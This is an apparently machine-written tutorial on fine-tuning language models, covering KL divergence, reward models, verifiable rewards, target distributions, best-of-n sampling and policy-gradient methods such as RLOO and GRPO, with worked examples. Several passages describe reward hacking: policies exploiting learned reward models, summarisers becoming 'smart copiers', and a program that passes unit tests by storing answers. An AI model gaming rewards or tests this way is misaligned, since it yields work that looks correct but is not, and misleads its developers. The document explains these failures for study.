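# Fine-tuning language models to match preferences and target distributions

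## Language models as probability distributions over text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how probable each continuation is and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that follows and shifts the probabilities towards answers that people prefer or that pass a test of correctness, towards the output of another model, or towards a mix of answers in proportions chosen by a designer.

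Language models need fine-tuning because pretraining teaches them to imitate text, including text we don't want them to produce. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that internet text contains insults, private details and falsehoods, and that a model that predicts such text well will also produce it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an example where the problem is how often a model makes a claim, not what it knows. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers.

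### Tokens, prompts and responses

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which was used in several early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input is the prompt x and the output is the response y, a string of tokens y₁, …, yₙ that ends with a special stop token. At each position the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

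The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each of them conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Lambert's *Course Prereqs* gives two reasons for preferring the sum to the product. A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, and sums are easier to differentiate, though very long sums also cause numerical problems.

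The factorisation means that the model never needs separate normalising. As Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) note in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, the probabilities of all complete responses add up to one because the probabilities at each step do. If we instead assign a score to each whole response, the scores need not add up to one, and we must divide them by a normalising constant Z(x), which is their sum over every possible response. The factorisation also makes scoring a given response much faster than generating one, because a single pass of the network gives the probabilities of all its tokens, while generation produces the tokens one after another.

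The distribution is also distinct from the procedure used to choose tokens from it. A user can take the most probable token at every step, or can sharpen the distribution by dividing the logits by a "temperature" below one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built a temperature of 0.7 into their starting model for tasks involving literary style, so training began from the sharpened distribution.

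### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. A language model is such a rule. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text produces the new situation, so each action has only one possible result. The model in training is therefore written π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. A frozen copy, usually from the start of training, serves as the reference model π_ref, and developers measure how far the policy has moved from it.

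Many implementations treat the whole response, instead of each token, as one action, and Lambert considers both approaches valid in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Treating the response as one action suits the usual case, in which a single reward r(x, y) arrives at the end. The aim is then to maximise the average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π_θ. Ordinary supervised learning cannot do this directly, because no one has labelled the right next token and gradients cannot pass back through the discrete sampling of tokens.

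### Entropy, KL divergence and supervised fine-tuning

Comparing a policy with its target, or with its starting point, requires a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first quantity needed is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is large when a distribution spreads its probability widely and zero when one outcome has all of it. If a prompt has only two possible answers, the distribution p = (0.5, 0.5) has entropy 0.69 and q = (0.9, 0.1) has entropy 0.33, using natural logarithms.

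The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of two distributions over samples from the first:

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance, because the order matters. In the example,

KL(p, q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(q, p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The gap widens as q becomes more lopsided. At q = (0.99, 0.01), KL(p, q) is about 1.61 and KL(q, p) is about 0.64. As the second answer's probability under q approaches zero, KL(p, q) grows without limit, but KL(q, p) never exceeds about 0.69.

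Let p be the target and q the policy. The forward KL, KL(p, q), is an average over samples from the target, and it heavily penalizes a policy that gives very little probability to an answer the target contains. The reverse KL, KL(q, p), is an average over the policy's own samples. An answer that the policy never gives adds nothing to this average, so the reverse KL penalizes missing answers only lightly, but it heavily penalizes answers that the target rules out. Textbooks therefore call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of probable answers.

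The forward and reverse KL divergences both reach zero when the policy matches the target, so the choice between them matters only before the policy gets there or when it cannot get there at all. Lambert reports a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning, which corresponds to the reverse KL, caused substantially less forgetting than supervised training, even though the mode-covering forward KL might be expected to preserve more of what a model already knows. The proposed explanation is that a pretrained model has many modes, and the reverse KL can move one of them towards the new task while leaving the others in place. This explanation assumes a simplified picture with one old mode and one new one.

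Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to change a model's answers, is a case of the forward KL. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts θ to make those responses more probable, which means minimising the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the dataset. Write p_D(y|x) for the share of each response among the dataset's answers to x. The forward KL from data to model is the average of log p_D(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x), and rearranging it gives the identity that Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, use:

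supervised loss = average over prompts of KL(p_D, π_θ) + entropy of the responses given their prompts

The entropy term depends only on the data, so it does not affect the gradient, and minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL. With p as the data and q as the model, the loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 is entropy, which training cannot reduce, and 0.51 is the divergence. The factorisation also makes the loss a sum over tokens, each predicted from the correct tokens before it. The model conditions on the prompt tokens, but the loss does not include terms for predicting them.

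Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce the responses in its dataset as often as they appear there. If half of the demonstrations repeat a misconception, a model that fits them perfectly will repeat it half the time. If the dataset has only one response to a prompt, the target distribution gives that response a probability of one, even if many other answers would be equally good.

### Two sources of reward

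A reward lets a developer judge responses that no one has written in advance. One source of rewards is human opinion. People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found these grades inconsistent in early trials, so they instead showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best.

The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into scores. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. With strengths written as exponentials of a reward, the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l is

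P(y_w beats y_l | x) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are short for the two rewards, r(x, y_w) and r(x, y_l), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. To fit a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded comparisons. This is maximum likelihood, as Lambert shows step by step. The four-way version in the work of Ziegler and colleagues replaces σ with a softmax over the four scores.

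The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a quantity to r that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy under a KL penalty either. A reward of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another therefore does not show that the first answer is better.

The quality of a reward model's scores depends on the labellers. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summaries. Despite this noise, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train for style. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation was less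 successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", taking whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy and the reward model learned this shortcut.

The other source of reward is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. For a sum, a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with the right one. For a program, the check runs unit tests. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function that earns a reward of 1 if it returns correct values for inputs 0, 1 and 10, and 0 if any is wrong. Other set-ups give partial credit.

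*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an openly released Chinese reasoning model, describes a reward for the model's first version with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen large-scale training exploit them. This failure is known as reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. A check is harder to fool but can still be too narrow. For example, a program that only stored the three Fibonacci values would pass all three tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also lists side effects that accompany the gains, including that models become less likely to decline to answer and their confidence becomes a poorer guide to their accuracy.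 Some tasks also have no such check. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training reintroduced learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

### On-policy and off-policy samples

A rollout is a response that the model generates during training, which is then scored with a reward. Training is on-policy when every update uses rollouts from the current model. Training on text from an older version of the model, another model or human writers is off-policy. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* explains that "on-policy" is used more loosely in work on preference data, where it covers responses from the checkpoint at which preference training began. Under the strict definition, those responses are off-policy after the first update.

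The mathematics requires the strict definition, because averaging over samples from the wrong distribution gives the wrong average. Importance weights correct this by multiplying each sample's contribution by its probability under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. For example, if the samples come from q = (0.9, 0.1) but the average should be over p = (0.5, 0.5), each sample of the common answer gets weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each sample of the rare one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted estimate is right on average, but a tenth of the samples carries half of the total weight, so estimates from small batches vary widely. Developers accept some of this noise so that they can take several training steps on each batch of rollouts before generating a new one.

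A reward model can become unreliable in the same way, because it is trained on one model's responses and then used to score another's. Ziegler and colleagues tested a version that kept collecting comparisons on new responses from the policy and retraining the reward model on them. For Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. Fresh data made no difference on the style tasks, perhaps because those rewards were easy to learn.

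### A short history

Rewards with a KL penalty are older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to write melodies and chemical formulas, rewarding them for obeying music theory or for drug-like properties and penalising them for diverging from a frozen pretrained copy. In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used the same method on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with rewards from human comparisons. Maximising a score tends to concentrate all the probability on a few sequences, so three months later Parshakova and colleagues introduced a distributional policy gradient, which instead trains the model to give each sequence a probability proportional to its score. They tested it on strings of 30 binary digits. Korbak later showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its KL-penalised form, is a special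 case of such distribution matching. In 2023 Direct Preference Optimization removed the separate reward model and the sampling loop by fitting the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Researchers had been training models with correctness checks since at least 2022, but the approach became central only after OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Lambert lists more than twenty technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 and notes that many of the training programs adapted for such models switch off the KL penalty.

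## The target distribution

The target distribution is the distribution the policy would have if training succeeded perfectly. Keeping or removing the KL penalty changes this target. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset determines it. A developer who starts from a reward or a rule must first turn a goal, such as "answer correctly" or "write about women as often as about men", into a probability for every possible response.

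### Scores and their normalising constant

The developer begins by giving every response an unnormalised score P(x, y), which is zero or positive. Only the ratios of scores matter, so a response with twice the score of another should appear twice as often. Dividing by the normalising constant gives the target:

p(y|x) = P(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y P(x, y)

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) calls such a score an energy-based model, a term from physics. Scores are easy to write down, because the designer can multiply the reference model's probability by any factor that expresses the wish, but they are harder to use. Developers can compare two responses using only the ratio of their scores, since Z(x) cancels. But Z(x) has too many terms to add up, so they have to estimate it. Even its exact value would not give them a way to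 generate text, because the score applies to a complete response and a language model needs a probability for each next token. Developers therefore train a policy to approximate the target.

An example shows how the common targets differ. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. B and C are acceptable and have a reward of 1, while A and D have a reward of 0. The reference model's average reward is therefore 0.35.

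### Tilting by the reward

The most common target multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

p*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's score by e^(1/β). At β = 1, the scores in the example are 0.60, 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and Z is 1.60. The target probabilities are 0.375 for A, 0.424 for B, 0.170 for C and 0.031 for D. B is now more probable than A, but A keeps more than a third of the probability because it started with so much. B and C have the same reward, so B is still two and a half times as probable as C.

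Anyone who maximises reward minus a KL penalty is aiming at this tilted target, even if they never write it down. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned it in 2019 without a derivation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved the equivalence. Write the objective for one prompt as

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref)

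where E_π is the average over responses from π. Now put the formula for p* into the reverse KL from policy to target:

KL(π, p*) = E_π[log π − log π_ref − r/β + log Z]

= log Z − (1/β) (E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref))

= log Z − J(π)/β

Z does not depend on the policy and β is positive, so any change that raises J lowers the divergence. If the policy can be any distribution, the best one is p*, where the divergence is zero. If the network cannot represent p*, maximising J still selects the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL. With many prompts, the same argument applies to the average over prompts.

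In the example, log Z is 0.471. The unchanged reference model has J = 0.35, so its divergence from the target is 0.471 − 0.35 = 0.121. A policy that always answers B gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.25) = 1.386, so its J is −0.386, which is worse than with no training.

The tilted target also has the highest average reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference stays within a fixed limit, provided β is chosen so that the target's divergence equals that limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows this and also proves that any policy within the limit whose average reward is at most ε below the best has a reverse KL of at most ε/β from the tilted target. Two algorithms that get nearly the best reward under the same limit must therefore end up near the same distribution, though the guarantee weakens as β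 shrinks.

### Keeping only acceptable responses

With a check v(x, y) that returns 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, a designer can ask for a model that never fails the check. The filtered target removes the failures and leaves the other responses in their old proportions:

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) v(x, y) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the share of the reference model's responses that pass, which is 0.35 in the example. The filtered target gives B a probability of 0.25/0.35 = 0.714 and C a probability of 0.286.

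Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) used this target in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* to train a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. They chose it because, of all the distributions that always pass, it is the closest to the reference model, measured by KL(p, π_ref). In the example its divergence is log(1/0.35) = 1.05, compared with 1.39 for always answering B and 2.30 for always answering C. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over the correct answers has an average reward of 1, so an algorithm that only maximises reward does not favour a varied distribution over one that always gives the same correct answer.

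The tilted target approaches the filtered target as β goes to zero. Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of the share of correct responses in the tilted target, because β itself has no obvious meaning. If the reference model passes with probability a, the odds of passing under the tilted target are e^(1/β) · a/(1 − a). In the example, β = 1 gives a pass rate of 59%, and a pass rate of 95% requires a β of about 0.28. On a harder prompt, where the reference model passes only 1% of the time, the same β of 0.28 gives a pass rate of 26%.

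The filtered target cannot replace the tilted one in the proof above, even though the two can be almost identical. An ordinary language model always gives some probability to wrong answers because of its softmax. The filtered target gives them none, so the reverse KL from policy to target is infinite. The forward KL remains finite, which is one reason the choice of fitting method matters.

### Setting the proportions

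Some wishes concern the whole collection of outputs. A biography of a man is no worse than a biography of a woman, but a model that writes almost only about men may still be undesirable. Khalifa and colleagues describe such wishes with features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which is a number computed from a text, and a required average for each feature. For example, φ₁ could be 1 for texts about sport, with a required average of 1, and φ₂ could be 1 for texts that mention a female character, with a required average of 0.5. Among all distributions with the right averages, they select the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. A theorem from information geometry guarantees that there is exactly one, provided that the requirements are compatible. Where no requirement is absolute, it normally has the form

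p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …) / Z

To find the weights λ that produce the required averages, the team drew a large sample from the original model, gave each text an importance weight of exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ) and computed the weighted average of each feature. They adjusted λ by gradient descent until these averages were close enough to the required ones. An absolute requirement, such as "every text is about sport", pushes its λ towards infinity. If all the requirements are absolute, the result is the filtered target.

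Suppose the designer of the four-response example wants half of all answers to be C or D, which together have a reference probability of 0.15. The solution multiplies the scores of C and D by 5.67, which gives λ = 1.73 and Z = 1.70. The target probabilities are 0.353 for A, 0.147 for B, 0.333 for C and 0.167 for D. A is still 2.4 times as probable as B, and C is twice as probable as D, as in the reference distribution.

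The main experiment used a version of GPT-2 that the team had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its outputs were about women, and the target was 50%. After training, the share was 36.7% according to the paper's table of results and 35.6% according to its text. A second experiment set targets for four proportions at once. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, against targets of 40% each. Business fell from 10.9% to 10.2% and sport from 19.5% to 11.9%, against targets of 10% each. The team also asked for biographies that were all about scientists and half about women, and got 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. All the changes were in the right direction, but large increases fell well short of their targets. Most of the shortfall probably comes from fitting the policy to the target distribution. The target distribution itself may also have been slightly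 off, because the search for λ stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points in a single proportion.

Korbak and colleagues are only partly right that reward maximisation cannot express such wishes because a reward judges one text at a time. Once λ is known, λφ(y) can serve as an ordinary reward, and with β = 1 the KL-penalised objective has the same target. But λ cannot be determined from any single text, because it depends on how often the reference model already produces the feature.

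### Taking the best of n

A target can also come from a procedure. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n responses and a program returns the one with the highest reward, so no training is necessary. If no two responses share a reward, the probability of returning y is

π_n(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

according to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. F(y) is the probability that one reference sample has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The first term covers all the cases in which none of the n samples beats y, and the second removes those in which all of them are worse.

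The four-response example includes responses with tied rewards, so the formula applies to each reward level. With n = 2, both samples earn 0 with probability 0.65² = 0.4225. If the program breaks ties at random, the responses at each level keep their reference proportions, and the probabilities are 0.390 for A, 0.413 for B, 0.165 for C and 0.033 for D. This distribution nearly matches the tilted target at β = 1 and matches it exactly at β = 1.07.

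An exact match always exists when there are only two levels of reward, because neither method changes the proportions within a level. It is rare otherwise. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n is a tilt by log F, a measure of rank, instead of by the reward itself. If B and C had a reward of 10 instead of 1, best-of-2 would return the same answers, but the tilted target at β = 1 would give B and C more than 99.9% of the probability.

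*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for rewards without ties, the match is exact only when the gap between a response's reward and the highest possible reward follows an exponential distribution. For long responses, the two methods become similar under weaker conditions. Yang and colleagues first proved this for tokens drawn independently of one another, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Their theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence need not vanish. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length. With a budget of 0.1 per token, a response of 100 tokens requires e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples, so the theorem offers little assurance about the best of 4 or 16 long answers.

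Many papers give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the example with n = 2, the formula gives 0.193, but the true value is 0.107. As n grows, the true value never exceeds 1.05, the divergence of the filtered target, while the formula grows without bound. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates.

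### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a model that maximises reward will always give the first. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose that on matters of opinion the model should instead give each answer as often as people prefer it. Their target extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two responses to all of them:

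p(y|x) = exp r(x, y) / Σ_y′ exp r(x, y′)

The reference model does not appear in this target. In the example, B and C each get probability 0.366, and A and D each get 0.134. To reach this target, training maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives all responses equal probability, so the earlier proof applies.

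Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty biases the outcome even if the reward model is perfect. At β = 1, the target's odds of one answer over another are the reference odds multiplied by the preference odds. If people prefer answer A to answer B by 51 to 49, but the reference model gives A a probability of 10% and B 90%, the tilted target gives A a probability of only 10.4%. The bias disappears only if the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

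However, ignoring the reference model can lead to unnatural output. Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model that was not trained on gibberish may give it respectable scores. When the team trained OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, on the pure preference-matching objective, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and a value this high means that the output no longer resembled natural text. The team then applied the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the others. This reduced the divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Because the comparison was with the reward model, these figures do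 not establish how closely the models matched the preferences of actual people.

The following table compares the targets on the four responses. The last two columns give the average reward and the KL divergence from target to reference.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.375 | 0.424 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
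| Filtered | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Half on C or D | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Best of 2 | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Preference matching | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

### Inference or reward maximisation

The formula for the tilted target has the same form as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with evidence to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted target as the posterior. For example, suppose a reviewer accepts each response from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted responses then follow the tilted target exactly. At β = 1, this reviewer always accepts B and C and accepts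 A and D 37% of the time. A reviewer who never accepts A or D produces the filtered target. With the tilted target as the posterior, training with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member with the smallest reverse KL.

This view separates the choice of target from the work of approximating it, which helps developers tell a bad target from a bad fit. An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who wanted very positive text from GPT-2, illustrates both failures. When they used the target's unnormalised score as a reward and simply maximised it, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. The objective was wrong, because its optimum is the single highest-scoring text. With an ordinary reward and a KL penalty, two sentences still made up almost 80% of the samples.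 That target preserves GPT-2's proportions among equally rewarded texts, so the repetition suggests a poor fit.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley question whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for fine-tuning at all. They argue that the divergence must explain the success of reinforcement learning with a KL term, because maximising reward without that term makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They would not want a model to produce only the best text even if the reward were perfect, partly because a full distribution conveys how uncertain the model is. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training, and gives little help with choosing settings such as β.

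*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) defends the inference view for models meant to predict the world. It argues that a KL penalty turns feedback into an update of the model's predictions. But it reports that explicit penalties often differ little in effect from stopping training at a given KL divergence. If so, the penalty term alone cannot explain why fine-tuning works.

Critics reply that an agent should choose the best action instead of sampling from a posterior. They see the KL penalty as a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to remain accurate. If variety is valuable, they argue, the reward should include it, because closeness to internet text is a crude substitute. The objection is strongest for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task needs ten acceptable responses in a row and the policy samples each from the tilted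 target in the example. It succeeds at each step with probability 0.594 and completes the task about once in 180 attempts, while a policy that always chose B would never fail.

The inference view can handle many steps by applying the target to whole sequences of actions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof of equivalence for complete trajectories. The difficulty remains if β stays at 1, because the reference model completes the ten-step task with probability 0.35¹⁰, or about 1 in 36,000, and a single reward point at the end multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A filtered target over trajectories would succeed every time and still keep the different ways of succeeding. When the agent's surroundings respond at random, though, tilting whole trajectories would also change the odds of events the agent cannot control.

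The two sides can describe the same objective, so the mathematics cannot settle their dispute. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) shows that a policy's divergence from the tilted target, multiplied by β, equals the penalised reward it loses, and that choosing the best action is the limit as β goes to zero. The two sides disagree about whether the reference model contains something valuable that the reward leaves out. For a program that either passes a complete set of tests or fails, it may contain very little. For an essay scored by an imperfect reward model, the reference probabilities may be the only protection against text that scores well but reads badly.

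## Fitting the target with the model's own samples

Developers usually have no samples from the target distribution to imitate, but they can sample from the policy. One family of methods draws responses from the policy or a close copy of it, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a number, and adds the results to the policy's weights. The methods differ mainly in how they choose this number, which determines which distribution the policy approaches during training.

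### The policy gradient and its baseline

Suppose that a developer only wants to raise the average reward on one prompt, Σ π_θ(y) r(y). The gradient of this sum is Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y), which has a term for every possible response. Because ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ/π_θ, it can be rewritten as an average over the policy's own samples:

∇E_π[r] = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E_π[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The program can now estimate the gradient from a few responses. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a formula, a unit test, or a human grade. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

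The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities always add up to one:

E_π[b ∇log π_θ(y)] = b Σ ∇π_θ(y) = b ∇1 = 0

This holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled response.

The effect of a baseline can be calculated for the four-response example, which has probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and a reward of 1 for B and C only. If the policy has one adjustable logit per response, the derivative of log π_θ(y) with respect to B's logit is 0.75 when the sample is B and −0.25 otherwise. The average update to that logit is 0.1625 with any baseline. The variance of an estimate from one sample is 0.120 without a baseline and 0.041 with b = 0.35, the average reward. If the developer adds 10 to every reward, the best answers stay the same, but the variance rises to 21.8 without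 a baseline and remains 0.041 with the new average reward as the baseline.

The average reward is a convenient baseline, but not the best one. Korbak and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when the baseline b is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each sample's gradient. For B's logit, this weighted average is 0.78 and cuts the variance to 0.005, but practitioners rarely use it.

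### Baselines from a group of samples

The developer has to estimate the average reward. A running average over all of training takes the least compute, but it applies the same baseline to easy and hard prompts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. PPO also limits, or clips, how much each update gains from changing a token's probability.

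A third way is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each response a baseline equal to the average reward of the others in its group. Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called an advantage, as is any reward minus its baseline. Suppose the policy produces four answers to a prompt, and only the first is correct, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. RLOO subtracts an average of 0 from the correct answer's reward and an average of 1/3 from each wrong answer's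 reward, so the advantages are 1 and −1/3. GRPO uses the group average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, calculated with the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. The advantages are 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Rewards of the four samples | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
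| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Including a response's own reward in the average matters little, because for a group of K samples it only multiplies every RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K, which a larger learning rate can offset. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 64, it multiplies the advantages by about 8 when one answer is correct and by 2 when 32 are. Prompts on which nearly all samples agree therefore gain weight, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result also depends on which formula for the standard deviation a program uses. If the formula divides by K − 1 instead of K, the first row of the table would have 1.5 and −0.5.

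When all the samples for a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt under either method. GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

Group baselines need more samples per prompt but no critic. PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that language models rarely need this complexity. Researchers designed PPO for agents that start from random weights and have highly variable gradients, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their runs, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. A plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their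 models and datasets, and RLOO also beat PPO and Direct Preference Optimization. The experiments used dialogue and summarisation tasks with learned rewards and nearly on-policy training, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning tasks or heavily reused samples.

### Weighting samples by the target

REINFORCE raises the average reward. If the goal is a particular distribution p(y) = P(y)/Z, the program needs a different multiplier. As in supervised fine-tuning, the entropy of the target does not depend on θ, so the direction that lowers the forward KL is

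−∇KL(p, π_θ) = Σ p(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = (1/Z) E_π[(P(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The middle expression is supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target, but the developer has no such samples. The last expression uses samples from the policy instead, with an importance weight to correct for the difference between the two distributions. This is the distributional policy gradient (DPG) that Parshakova and colleagues introduced. For a single prompt, the factor 1/Z only changes the step size, so the program can leave it out. The program then multiplies each sample's gradient by P(y)/π_θ(y), where REINFORCE would use r(y).

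The two can be identical at the first step. With the filtered target and a policy that still equals the reference model, the weight P(y)/π_θ(y), like the reward, is 1 for B and C and 0 for A and D.

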